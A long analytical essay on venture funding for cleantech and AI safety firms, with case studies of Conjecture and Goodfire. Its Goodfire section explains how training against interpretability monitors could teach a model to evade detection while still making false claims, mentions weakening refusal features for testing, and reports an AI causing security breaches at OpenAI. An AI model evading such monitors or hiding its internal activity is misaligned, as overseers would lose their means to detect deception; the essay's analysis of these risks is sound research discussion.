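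The first two reasons make it expensive to find out whether an idea works. The study estimates that testing a cleantech idea costs about ten times as much as testing a comparable software idea. If a software test costs $10 million, a cleantech test costs $100 million, and one idea in ten succeeds in either field, investors spend $100 million per success in software and $1 billion in cleantech. The winning cleantech company must then return more than $1 billion for its investors to make a profit, in a market where customers choose mainly on price.

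The economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda argued more generally in 2020 that venture capital suits only a narrow band of innovations. *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy* (van den Heuvel and Popp, 2022) summarizes their reasoning about software. A software startup needs relatively little capital, and its investors soon learn whether the product works and whether anyone wants it, so they can stop funding a bad idea before spending much on it. An innovation that is very valuable to society can still fall outside this band if it is expensive to test.

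Medical technology complicates this argument because drugs also take years and a great deal of money to develop. Gaddy and colleagues explain the difference by who buys the companies. Large drug companies will often buy a startup after its drug passes an important trial but before it is approved, so the investors get their money before the most expensive stage. Energy companies, by contrast, were pulling out of renewables. Shell announced in 2009 that it would stop investing in wind and solar, and BP left the solar business in 2011. This explanation is plausible, but the difference in the data is modest, with 6% of medical startups finding a buyer on good terms compared with just under 4% in cleantech.

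### Or too few customers

Van den Heuvel and Popp doubt that high costs and slow development were the main problem. They used CrunchBase data on about 149,000 US companies founded between 2000 and 2020. Energy startups built around software needed only about half as much money after their Series A as other clean energy companies ($49.6 million compared with $94.2 million, among those that exited), so they should have kept doing well if cost were the main problem.

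Digital energy startups did well at first, but among those that raised a Series A from 2014 on, the share that exited fell to the low level of the rest of the field. Investors noticed, and the share of digital energy startups that raised a Series A fell from about 25% of those founded in 2011 to little more than 5% of those founded in 2016 and 2017.

The researchers also tested whether investors were neglecting good clean energy companies. If money were unusually scarce in clean energy, investors would fund only the best startups there, and those should beat the unfunded ones by a wider margin than in other fields. The margin was narrower instead. Among startups founded from 2010 to 2016, raising a Series A was associated with a 36-percentage-point higher chance of exit in both software and biotechnology, compared with 12 points in digital energy and 3 points in other clean energy. Neither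 of the two energy figures was statistically distinguishable from zero.

These tests count any sale as a success, including sales at a loss. The researchers also downloaded the data in May 2021, when a company founded in 2016 was only about five years old. They left out companies that still seemed to be raising money or seeking a buyer, but slow development could explain part of the result.

Van den Heuvel and Popp blame weak demand instead. Buyers of clean energy don't pay for the pollution they avoid unless a government taxes or limits pollution, so demand depends on voters and legislators. To test this, the researchers used Republican Scott Brown's unexpected win in the January 2010 election for the late Ted Kennedy's Senate seat. His win gave Republicans enough votes to block a bill, already passed by the House, that would have created a national carbon market.

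Clean energy companies made up 4.9% of startups raising their first Series A in the nine months before the election upset, and 3.7% in the nine months after. Compared with software startups funded at the same times, clean energy startups funded in the six months before the upset were also much less likely to raise another round than those funded just after. The researchers infer that investors had been accepting weaker companies because they expected help from new climate laws.

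The idea is clever, but the evidence is weak. The sample included only 34 clean energy startups, and the result for later rounds is no longer statistically significant when the window is nine months instead of six. An international climate summit had also failed in December 2009, so Brown's victory wasn't the only bad news.

Demand and cost can both matter. The researchers add that energy companies rarely produce the very large returns venture funds depend on, because their electricity is the same as anyone else's. The best clean energy investment in their data, the software company Opower, returned 56 times the Series A money, while 36 companies in software generally returned more than 100 times.

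### What investors and companies did next

Venture investment in cleantech fell from over $5 billion in 2008 to $2 billion in 2013, and the number of new companies fell from 75 in 2007 to 24 in 2013. The remaining investment shifted toward software and toward financing proven technology. Some hardware companies also moved toward software. Gaddy and colleagues cite Bridgelux, a lighting company that sold the rest of its LED hardware business in 2015 to concentrate on lighting controlled by software.

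Bridgelux is the only such company they name, though they weren't looking for changes of plan. Investors seem to have changed this field mostly by choosing different companies. In Cambridge Associates' data, manufacturers of renewable energy equipment received $5.5 billion from funds that first invested in them between 2005 and 2009, but only $0.2 billion from funds that first invested between 2015 and 2019. Gaddy and colleagues warn founders against concluding that every cleantech company should be "a software company in disguise," because software alone can't replace the world's energy systems.

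They proposed other sources of money instead. In 2015, Bill Gates and other wealthy investors had promised to fund early-stage companies and wait longer for a return, and twenty countries had pledged to double their public research spending to $30 billion by 2020. Public money seems to help at the start. Van den Heuvel and Popp found that government funding in a startup's first two years was associated with a 21-point higher chance of raising a Series A, compared with 11 points for private seed money. But companies that had received government funding were no more likely to exit later, as one would expect if the main problem was a lack of customers.

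By 2023, infrastructure funds and industrial companies were paying for many of the projects that venture funds had once tried to finance. *Climate Tech's Evolution* (Baran, 2023), a Cambridge Associates paper, reports that climate tech investments made from 2006 to 2008 had lost between 33% and 42% of their capital, compared with 13% to 19% for private equity and venture capital as a whole. For investments made from 2016 to 2018, losses were around 1% or less in both groups. But those figures date from the end of 2021, when the newer investments were young and valuations were high.

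The newest data are less flattering. These are Cambridge Associates' figures for early-stage clean technology investments at the end of 2025, before fees:

| Year of first investment | Cash returned per dollar | Cash plus remaining value | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 5.8% |
| 2005–2009 | $0.60 | $0.70 | −3.2% |
| 2010–2014 | $1.50 | $1.70 | 8.9% |
| 2015–2019 | $0.80 | $1.50 | 11.0% |
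| 2020–2024 | $0.10 | $1.60 | 19.5% |

Later investors did better than those who invested during the boom, but the 19.5% is based almost entirely on estimates of what unsold companies are worth. Fees typically take about 3.2 percentage points, which would reduce the 11.0% to around 8%. US venture funds as a whole returned 16.0% a year after fees in the ten years to March 2026, according to Cambridge Associates' *US Venture Capital Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different countries and periods, but early-stage clean technology still appears to lag. With later stages included, the 2015–2019 investments returned 16.3% a year before fees. About three quarters of that money went to developing and owning renewable power projects, which is a very different business from inventing a new solar cell.

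Policy has also turned against the field again, as the US rolled back incentives for clean energy in 2025 (DealStreetAsia, *Climate private equity fund returns are finally catching up*). Climate funds are having their worst year for fundraising since 2015, yet large sums are going into the technologies they back (Rozmaryn, 2026, *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015*). Much of the new demand comes from data centers (McDonnell, 2026, *Data centers drive a surge in climate tech funding*). This fits van den Heuvel and Popp's account fairly well, since data center operators need the electricity whether or not they care about the climate.

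The energy companies Fervo and X-energy went public in spring 2026. EFI Foundation's *Fervo and X-Energy* (2026) attributes part of their success to federal support. It is too early to count them as lasting wins. By October a short seller, who profits if the share price falls, was claiming that Fervo was "unraveling," although Heatmap News' *Geothermal Insiders Unpack the Fervo Short* (2026) found the reality more complicated.

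### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

None of these studies discusses AI safety, so any lesson for it is an inference. The closest similarity between clean energy and AI safety is that customers don't pay for much of the benefit. An AI developer that buys a test of its model for dangerous biological knowledge may avoid a scandal or a lawsuit, but most of the people the test protects will never be the developer's customers. The testing company can charge only for what the developer gains. This problem is smaller for software that blocks attacks on a customer's own systems, because that customer receives most of the benefit.

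Safety companies may also depend on policy, as cleantech companies did. A law requiring outside tests of AI models could create a market very quickly, and a founder who expects such a law can honestly project a large market to investors. If the law doesn't pass, the company will have hired staff and accepted a valuation based on customers it doesn't have. A founder could reduce this risk by estimating how many customers would buy the product under current law and raising only as much as those sales could justify.

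A company that sells AI safety tests or monitoring software has much lower costs than a solar manufacturer. It doesn't need a factory, can often show a working product within months, and can learn from its first few customers whether anyone will pay. By Lerner and Nanda's criteria, it is a much better candidate for venture capital. But digital energy startups also had low costs, and investors still lost interest in them.

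Cleantech companies entered an enormous market with products that customers could not tell apart from cheaper ones. A specialized AI safety company has nearly the opposite problem. It may have only a dozen possible customers, but few rivals who can do the same work. If its founders move into general AI tools to satisfy investors, they gain a larger market but may lose that advantage and have to compete on price with much bigger companies.

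## Conjecture: an alignment lab that added commercial products

Conjecture, a London company, began in 2022 as an alignment research lab. It later sold transcription software and then offered general AI tools to businesses. Nobody was paying for its research, so it had no specialized safety product to give up. Some people in AI safety expected its investors to push it toward products. But in the same period, a possible source of charitable money disappeared, the founders lost faith in their first research plan, and the first product made little progress.

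### A for-profit lab

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, an online group that trained large language models and released them for anyone to use. Conjecture's *Our Story* dates the founding to March 2022, although a team of four was already at work in late 2021.

The company raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the launch notice from April 2022, calls this venture backing but names only individual investors. They include former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Another was Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Tezos, for which Alfour's previous company wrote core software. The venture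 firm Plural also has a page on Conjecture, which lists Ian Hogarth as the investor and cites the unsolved problem of alignment as a reason for getting involved.

People who invest their own money can accept a lower return to support a cause they care about. It is unclear how much of the $10 million came from such people and how much from funds, so the return calculations of a large venture fund may apply only loosely here.

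Conjecture's founders chose a for-profit company because they expected to raise money faster that way and still keep most of their freedom to pursue alignment research. According to the job site Otta, they also planned to use profits to pay for deeper research. Products were therefore part of the plan early on, even though the company launched with research and no product.

Outside investors owned around a third of the company by 2023, and the founders held most of the votes. If the $10 million bought that third, the investors valued the company at about $30 million, including the $10 million. If later rounds had halved their stake to a sixth, a tenfold return would have required a sale at $600 million. A larger AI company might pay that much for a lab without customers if it wanted the lab's staff or discoveries. Otherwise, the lab would need a product that sold very well.

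### From interpretability to "cognitive emulation"

Conjecture's first research agenda ran from March to November 2022. Much of it was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. One project divided a network's possible internal states into regions where the network behaves in a simple, linear way. Another used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split a model's internal activity into simpler parts. The best-received work was more conceptual and described a language model as a simulator of whatever person or process might have written the text so far.

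The company worked in short bursts and published early findings, on the theory that one big success would make up for many failures. Venture funds work on the same theory, but Conjecture had only one small team. By November 2022 its leaders had written publicly that they were disappointed with the results.

In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a speech-to-text program sold to consumers by subscription. It competed with several established transcription services and with Whisper, a free model from OpenAI. Verbalize had no obvious connection to alignment, so it would have helped the company's mission mainly by earning money.

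The company announced its new research direction, cognitive emulation, on February 25, 2023. The goal, according to a copy of the announcement's summary on Longterm Wiki, was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. The company planned to build systems whose limits people could know in advance, and to leave the harder problem of giving an AI the right goals for later.

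*Conjecture* (Leahy, 2024), a post for the company's second anniversary, explained the method. Engineers break a task into small steps that resemble human reasoning, combine a language model with ordinary software to perform each step reliably, and then assemble the steps into larger tasks. Reliability matters because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time.

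Leahy wrote that the building blocks would work with "perfect accuracy," but gave no test results. He also called cognitive emulation "the AI businesses actually want to buy" and mentioned the first enterprise customers without naming them. By then a single project was supposed to serve both safety and sales. A system that follows instructions exactly is useful to a bank, and it may also be easier to control. But this overlap makes it hard for outsiders to recognize a shift from safety toward commercial work, since the same engineer could be doing alignment research or ordinary product work.

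The company lost some of its researchers because of the change. Many of the interpretability staff left afterward, including Lee Sharkey, who was lead author on the sparse autoencoder work.

### The critique of June 2023

In June 2023, anonymous critics published an assessment of Conjecture as part of a series on AI safety organizations. They estimated that about a third of its staff of at least 22 were working on products. According to the critics, Conjecture had tried to raise money from safety-minded investors to become an alignment research organization, but largely failed and then turned toward venture capital. They attributed the company's slower growth in 2023 mainly to a shortage of money.

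The critics saw no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. They expected any successful product to attract imitators, who could build a better version on the most advanced models available. Conjecture would then have to either train models of that quality itself, adding to the race between AI developers, or buy access from one of those developers, helping to fund the race. They conceded that Conjecture's contribution to the race would be much smaller than Anthropic's.

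Companies that sell general AI tools do face this dilemma, though keeping up with the largest developers was probably never practical for Conjecture. It says it built its own language models, but $10 million is far too little to compete with those developers, so a company of its size would more likely have become their customer.

The critics also recommended a rule that would transfer voting control to an independent board once the company reached a certain valuation or advanced AI seemed close. They compared Conjecture unfavorably with OpenAI, which at the time capped its investors' profits and answered to a nonprofit. The rule would have limited the founders as much as the investors, since the founders held most of the votes.

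Conjecture's leaders rejected the assessment as a "hit piece." They said it contained inaccuracies, criticized strategies the company had already abandoned, and relied on private conversations whose details were too vague to answer. They agreed that their research output had been weak and noted that they had said so publicly. They declined to respond line by line, so they neither confirmed nor denied the estimate of how many staff worked on products or the account of the failed funding round.

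According to the reply, most of the critics' material came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, and with about 15 people who helped distribute its money. The critics answered that more than 90% of the piece was based on public information and their own impressions. They softened the tone and removed some details about growth plans, but kept their main conclusions.

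The two sides also disagreed about how investors affect AI companies. Conjecture's leaders wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because they had always wanted to, not because investors demanded it. This applies the argument from selection to the largest companies. The argument may be right about the founders' motives, but they still needed investors to pay for the computers.

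The account of the failed round deserves some weight because it is specific and Conjecture had a chance to deny it. But it comes from anonymous people who relied partly on confidential sources, and they called the attempted round a Series B, which is odd for a company whose only known funding was seed money.

### What happened to the company

Conjecture does not seem to have announced any later funding round. Otta lists two seed rounds of $10 million each, in February and October 2022. The critics knew of only about $10 million in total, so Otta may have counted one round twice.

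The company must have found other funding or spent very little. It had about 20 employees in early 2024. If each cost $200,000 a year, including computing, the $10 million would have run out in late 2024. Customers may have covered part of the shortfall, and existing investors sometimes add money without announcing it.

In December 2024 the company published a plan for what it called cognitive software, its broadest description yet of what it wanted to build. The plan is still the newest article listed on its website, where the company still says it develops language models and controllable AI systems for customers.

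In March 2026, Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end. The podcast Modern CTO describes him as the company's chief executive until 2026 and now as US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. As of late 2026, Conjecture therefore appears to be closing or to have closed, regardless of what its website offers. If no buyer appears, the investors will probably lose most of their money, as they do in many venture investments.

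### Why the company changed

Investors had little formal power to order the change. They owned a minority of the shares, and there is no public evidence that they threatened the founders or used a veto. Any influence they had would have come mainly from the company's need for another funding round. The critics thought this would be enough, because many of the backers seemed to have little interest in alignment. One reader of the critique, who had spoken with current and former staff, replied that the investors knew the founders wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and were more sympathetic than most investors. Both accounts are secondhand, and they may each be true of different investors.

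The company's public positions suggest that its investors had little control over it. In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the company's reply to critics favored a ban on developing superintelligence. Investors hoping for a very large AI company are unlikely to have asked for either. But a pause would have held back Conjecture's biggest rivals while doing little harm to a company selling reliable software, so Conjecture gave up relatively little by taking these positions.

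The lack of philanthropic money explains more, at least for Verbalize. If the critics are right about the order of events, Conjecture turned to venture investors after failing to raise research money from people who cared about safety. In that case, the pressure to sell something came from having no other way to pay the staff.

It is harder to say whether FTX's collapse caused that failure. Conjecture was talking to the Future Fund in August 2022, and FTX went bankrupt that November. The bankruptcy would have ended those talks unless the fund and its advisers had already turned the company down. The critics gave no date for the failed round, but they wrote that safety-minded funders had offered Conjecture much less than it asked for, and many of those funders may simply have doubted the research. The collapse presumably made fundraising harder in any case, since FTX's other grantees now needed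 money from the same few donors.

The for-profit structure may also have made it harder for Conjecture to raise donations. A charitable grant to a business also benefits its shareholders, so some donors will prefer a nonprofit doing similar work. The decision to attract investment this way in early 2022 could therefore have left Conjecture more dependent on investors a year later, even without any demands from them.

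The most convincing explanation for the new research direction is a change of mind. Leahy dates the first ideas for cognitive emulation to late summer 2022, before FTX failed, and describes many months of dead ends with earlier methods. That account is from 2024, when the company had customers to impress, and a founder has good reason to describe a change of plan as a discovery. But the disappointment with earlier methods was already on record in 2022. In a talk at MIT in 2023, Leahy also argued that interpretability would probably not make advanced AI safe and was likely to be dangerous by default, which would not have mattered to an investor who only wanted revenue.

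Money could still have influenced which new idea the founders chose. When several research directions are unproven, one that businesses might pay for is easier to finance, and a founder may sincerely come to find it more promising. Neither the critique nor the company's own account can rule this out. Testing it would require the founders' notes from autumn 2022, including the ideas they rejected.

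Ordinary trouble finding customers explains much of what came later. The critics had seen no sign of commercial success for Verbalize by June 2023, although the product was only a few months old. Conjecture then moved from consumers to businesses, and in early 2024 it was looking for a few more partners. Many startups change products this way when the first one doesn't sell, whoever their investors are. The final product was aimed at a much larger market than transcription, which a venture fund would also want, so the choice of market alone can't show whether the change came from weak sales or pressure from investors.

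A large grant in 2022 would probably have kept more of the staff on research and might have made Verbalize unnecessary. It is less likely to have saved the interpretability team, because the founders had stopped believing in that work.

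## Goodfire: interpretability as a billion-dollar business

Unlike Conjecture's founders, who lost faith in interpretability, Goodfire's founders built a company around it. Goodfire started in San Francisco in June 2024 and sells tools for finding concepts inside a neural network, changing them, and watching for them while the model is in use. It had raised $207 million by February 2026, when investors valued it at $1.25 billion. Later that year OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire described a wider market to investors and customers with each funding round.

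### A plan that came before the investors

Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, traces Goodfire to a post that its future chief executive, Eric Ho, published in December 2023. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, an AI recruiting company that raised about $80 million, and had left because he was concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. In the post, *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, he listed 11 kinds of business that might make AI safer and make money.

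Ho argued that a venture-funded company can grow faster than a nonprofit, because donors' generosity doesn't limit it, and can attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. Ho conceded that any one such company will probably fail. Ho also guessed, by comparison with finance and cybersecurity, that "mid to high single digit percentages of overall AI spend" would go to risk and compliance.

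At 7%, customers would have to spend about $71 billion a year on AI before risk and compliance became a $5 billion market, the size the $500 million fund in the earlier example needs. If interpretability made up a tenth of risk and compliance spending, customers would have to spend $714 billion a year on AI before interpretability alone became a market that size. Ho's guess therefore supports a large company selling many risk products better than one selling only interpretability. The analogy is also loose. Banks pay for compliance because regulators make them, and businesses pay for security because breaches cost them money. Nobody had to buy interpretability in 2023, though Ho thought regulators might eventually require it.

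Interpretability software was one of the last ideas on the list. Ho expected it to help researchers and to appeal to companies that must explain their models' decisions, but he called the field "quite early."

Ho recommended incorporating as a public benefit corporation, and Goodfire did so. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Ho thought that stricter arrangements would make it harder to raise money. Ho also thought they would do little good at companies that pose little catastrophic risk themselves. Ho's main safeguard was to choose a business that makes money in a way consistent with its mission.

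A reader from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, doubted that this would be easy. A company might sell a product to pay for safety research and then move its best people to the product, because its survival depends on sales. Each such decision is easy to justify at the time, and by then some investors and employees have joined only for the product. Another reader replied that the comparison holds only if the research could have been funded another way, which was often not possible.

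### How the tools work

As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Each position in a list is a neuron. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading neurons individually reveals little. Goodfire's early tools relied on sparse autoencoders, the technique that Conjecture's researchers had also used. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of features:

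x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. Training keeps the sum close to x and nearly all the f values at zero, so any passage activates only a few features. People or other AI models then label each feature, for example "sarcasm," based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

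The product's main uses all follow from this equation. To change the model's behavior, an engineer adds a positive or negative multiple of d to the activations as the model runs. To monitor a deployed model, the engineer sets an alarm for when f passes a threshold. To train with interpretability, the engineer makes f part of the score that training optimizes.

Goodfire sold the first two through Ember, a service it launched in December 2024 for two of Meta's freely available Llama models. Users could search for a feature by name, or describe the behavior they wanted and let Ember choose the features. They could also supply pairs of good and bad answers, and Ember would find the features that best separated the good from the bad.

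Contrary Research describes several demonstrations. In one, Goodfire suppressed the features for celebrities, and the model called Brad Pitt "a very interesting character" but gave no biographical details. In another, a feature that detects requests for code switched the model to more detailed programming instructions. A third stopped the model mid-answer when it was about to discuss Coca-Cola, so that it could look up approved material first.

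The same operations are useful for safety. A tester can weaken the features linked to refusing harmful requests and see what the model does, or search for prompts that activate harmful features. But the celebrity demonstration also shows that a model may still contain a fact it no longer mentions, so anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge would need to check that no other prompt or feature brings it back.

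Ember also had cheap substitutes for many of its commercial uses. A developer who wants a friendlier chatbot can rewrite its instructions, and one who wants to sort sarcastic messages can train a small separate model. Ember offered finer control, but customers would pay for it only where the simpler methods weren't good enough.

Goodfire has since added other methods. One from 2025, called SPD, identifies components of a model that may have contributed to an answer and removes them one by one. If the answer stays the same without a component, researchers can conclude that the component wasn't involved, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

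### The rounds and the markets

| Date | Round | Main customers or uses Goodfire named |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million seed, led by Lightspeed | Developers who need to debug and edit AI models |
| April 2025 | $50 million Series A, led by Menlo Ventures | Businesses and model developers, on one platform for any model |
| February 2026 | $150 million Series B, led by B Capital, at a $1.25 billion valuation | Teams building frontier or high-stakes models, and scientists |

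*Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders had experienced harm from unintended model behavior. That suggests the problem is common, but most of those businesses could address it with better testing or a different model. The announcement also listed helping to "mitigate catastrophic risks" as part of the company's purpose.

Anthropic joined the Series A, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* now described Ember as a "universal, model-agnostic platform" that customers could use to control a model, train it or discover what it had learned. An investor from Menlo emphasized what it could do for enterprises.

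Ember, as first sold, could not bring in enough revenue to support Goodfire's valuation. Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens (pieces of text) for the smaller Llama model and $1.90 for the larger, and limited each customer to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer running the larger model at that limit all year would use about 26 billion tokens and pay roughly $50,000. At ten times revenue, a $1.25 billion valuation requires $125 million in yearly sales, or 2,500 such customers. Large customers could presumably negotiate higher limits, but Goodfire still needed to sell something more expensive.

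Contrary Research puts the market for explainable AI at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion in 2030, and the market for drug discovery at $8 billion to $10 billion by 2030. A tenth of the explainable AI market in 2030 would bring in $2.5 billion a year, more than enough for a large venture fund. But "explainable AI" also covers tools for auditing fairness and tracing decisions, many of which don't examine the inside of a large neural network. Contrary Research is part of a venture firm, so it has a reason to prefer the broad definition. Goodfire's market is probably a small part of these totals, though it could grow quickly if AI developers come to depend on interpretability tools.

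By February 2026, Goodfire was describing its product as a "model design environment." According to the company's Series B announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, customers use it to examine models and training data, improve a model's behavior and monitor it after release. Goodfire's researchers work alongside them in the same system. Goodfire is now marketing Silico, which includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Access is by request, according to the company's *Build AI models the way you write software*.

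Goodfire says it works "deeply and selectively" with its partners, so each contract can be much larger than for a business that charges by the token. If a customer pays $5 million a year, 25 customers would supply the $125 million. But researchers who work closely with each customer are expensive, so an acquirer might pay only five times revenue, and Goodfire would then need 50 such customers. The Silico agent could help if it takes over much of the researchers' work.

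Goodfire's named customers and partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute (a nonprofit that builds AI models of DNA) and the Japanese internet company Rakuten. Contrary Research also reports that several frontier developers, which it does not name, use Ember in their internal evaluations. Goodfire's funding announcements contain no revenue figures, and a research partner may pay very little, so these names do not establish that the company has a large business.

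### Hallucinations and Alzheimer's disease

The Series B announcement gives one main result for each half of the business. For model design, Goodfire used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations, its confident false statements. The value of that depends on how often the model hallucinated before. Few businesses could rely on a model that went from hallucinating in 40% of its answers to 20%, but a cut from 2% to 1% might let a company use the model for work it previously gave to people. A customer would also want to know whether the model stayed as useful, since a model can avoid false statements by answering fewer questions.

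Goodfire examined a model that the startup Prima Mente built to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments that circulate outside cells, and found that it relied mainly on the length of the fragments. According to SiliconANGLE, the scientific literature had no data on whether fragment length was useful for diagnosis. Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data.

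The result shows a real use for interpretability, because the model had picked up a pattern that people could then state and test. It doesn't establish a new diagnostic test, because fragment length could separate patients from healthy people for a biological reason or partly because laboratories handled the two groups' samples differently. Researchers would need to measure it in new patients from other clinics. Goodfire lists finding such misleading patterns among its services for life-science partners.

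Goodfire took an early interest in biology and had begun working with the Arc Institute by February 2025, before its Series A. Goodfire's researchers trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Evo 2, Arc's DNA model, and found features matching known structures, such as the boundaries between the coding and noncoding parts of a gene. When they compared the features with existing maps of the genome, most matched well. Partnerships in materials science and genomic medicine followed in July and September 2025, according to Goodfire's list of announcements.

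Before Goodfire, chief scientist Tom McGrath had worked on similar questions at Google DeepMind, where he helped write a paper in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. The move into science therefore seems to come at least partly from a founder's interests. It also opens markets that don't depend on anyone paying for safety.

### Training a model on what the tools detect

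At the Series B, Goodfire said it was putting more effort into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A simple way to add interpretability is to use the score

R = A − λh,

where A is the quality of the answer, h is the strength of a feature linked to unsupported claims, and λ sets how much that feature counts. A model can then lose points for an unsupported claim before anyone has checked the facts.

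Critics of this kind of training fear that it will teach models to evade detection by the tools. A model can lower h by making fewer unsupported claims, or by making just as many with internal activity that the feature no longer picks up. The score is the same either way, so it does not favor the honest solution.

Suppose a model makes false claims in 10 of every 100 answers and a monitor catches 8 of them. After training, the monitor raises only 2 alarms per 100 answers. If it still catches 80% of false claims, the model now makes them in 2.5 of every 100 answers. If training has left the monitor catching only 20%, the model still makes them in 10. Someone who looks only at the alarms can't tell whether training succeeded or failed completely, and if it failed, they have also lost a monitor that used to work.

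Goodfire argues that training with interpretability is better than the usual method. Developers now feed a model large amounts of data and watch a few summary measures, often without knowing what it has learned or why. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho contrasted this with designing a model intentionally. Goodfire says interpretability can give developers much richer feedback and let them change the specific parts of a model that produce a behavior. Ordinary training can create hidden problems too, since a model that people rate on its answers may learn to sound right even when it is wrong. But the critics' worry remains, because richer feedback also gives the model more signals it could learn to evade.

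Both sides could be right about different behaviors. A developer can check for hallucinations by comparing answers with known facts, and would soon notice if a monitor stopped working. Checking whether a model is deceiving its developers is much harder, and a tool that reads the model's internal activity may be among the few sources of evidence. Training on that tool's output would be far riskier, even though the method is the same. The danger for Goodfire is that success with hallucinations leads customers to apply the method to behavior they can't check independently.

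Developers can reduce the risk by reading the features from a frozen copy of the original model, so that the model in training can't lower its score just by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn to write false answers that monitoring the frozen copy doesn't catch. Developers can also keep some monitors out of training and use them only for testing. This works only if those monitors measure something sufficiently different from the ones used in training, and if the developer doesn't keep retraining until they also show a good result.

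Goodfire has another method that mostly avoids the problem. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes its models' training data, described Goodfire's study of preference training in its Olmo 3 model. In preference training, a model learns from hundreds of thousands of pairs of better and worse answers. It had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction.

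Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested ways to fix the problem without losing the other improvements. The method can also predict changes before a full training run, including ones nobody would think to test for. In this case, it found that training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

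Correcting the training data puts much less pressure on a model to evade a monitor than scoring its internal activity does. The work is useful for safety and also easy to sell, since any company that trains models would like to know how its data will affect them. But Goodfire could trace the problem because Ai2 publishes its data, training recipes and intermediate model versions. The largest developers keep theirs private, so Goodfire can do the same work for them only if they invite it in as a partner.

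Current interpretability tools warrant some caution. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. His team is turning to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools in some of the monitors it runs on deployed models. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

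This is a mixed result for Goodfire's business. At least one leading developer finds interpretability useful enough for daily operations. An imperfect tool can still sell, because a customer with other safeguards can benefit from an extra alarm that sometimes fails. But Anthropic built its own monitors, and Goodfire's promise to specify "exactly how AI behaves" goes well beyond what Lindsey thinks current tools can do.

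### An approach from OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire about buying or partnering with the startup, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported. Cammarata had praised Goodfire when it raised its seed round, before he joined the company.

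Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale to OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise, according to the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. "More valuable" could mean a higher price later or doing more good as an independent company, and Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives. His account is secondhand, and neither company seems to have explained the decision publicly.

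A sale at $5 billion would have been a very good result for investors. The Series B investors paid $150 million for about 12% of the company, assuming the $1.25 billion valuation included their money. In less than a year, their shares would have been worth $600 million, four times what they paid. If Goodfire had sold 20% of the company in each of its seed and Series A rounds, which is only a guess, the seed investors would have had about 14% left after the Series B, and their $7 million would have become roughly $700 million.

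A 10% stake in the company would have returned all of a $500 million fund in the sale, but only a sixth of a $3 billion fund, whose managers might prefer to wait.

If the founders cared only about money, refusing was a large gamble. Suppose they expected a 50% chance of a larger exit later and a 50% chance of nothing. The later exit would have to exceed $10 billion on average to beat the offer, or $20 billion under the square-root rule from the earlier example. The founders may have been that optimistic, or have thought a total loss unlikely. They may also have wanted to stay independent. Other AI developers would hesitate to open their models to a company that OpenAI owned, and Anthropic, a Goodfire shareholder, would have had a particular reason to object to the sale.

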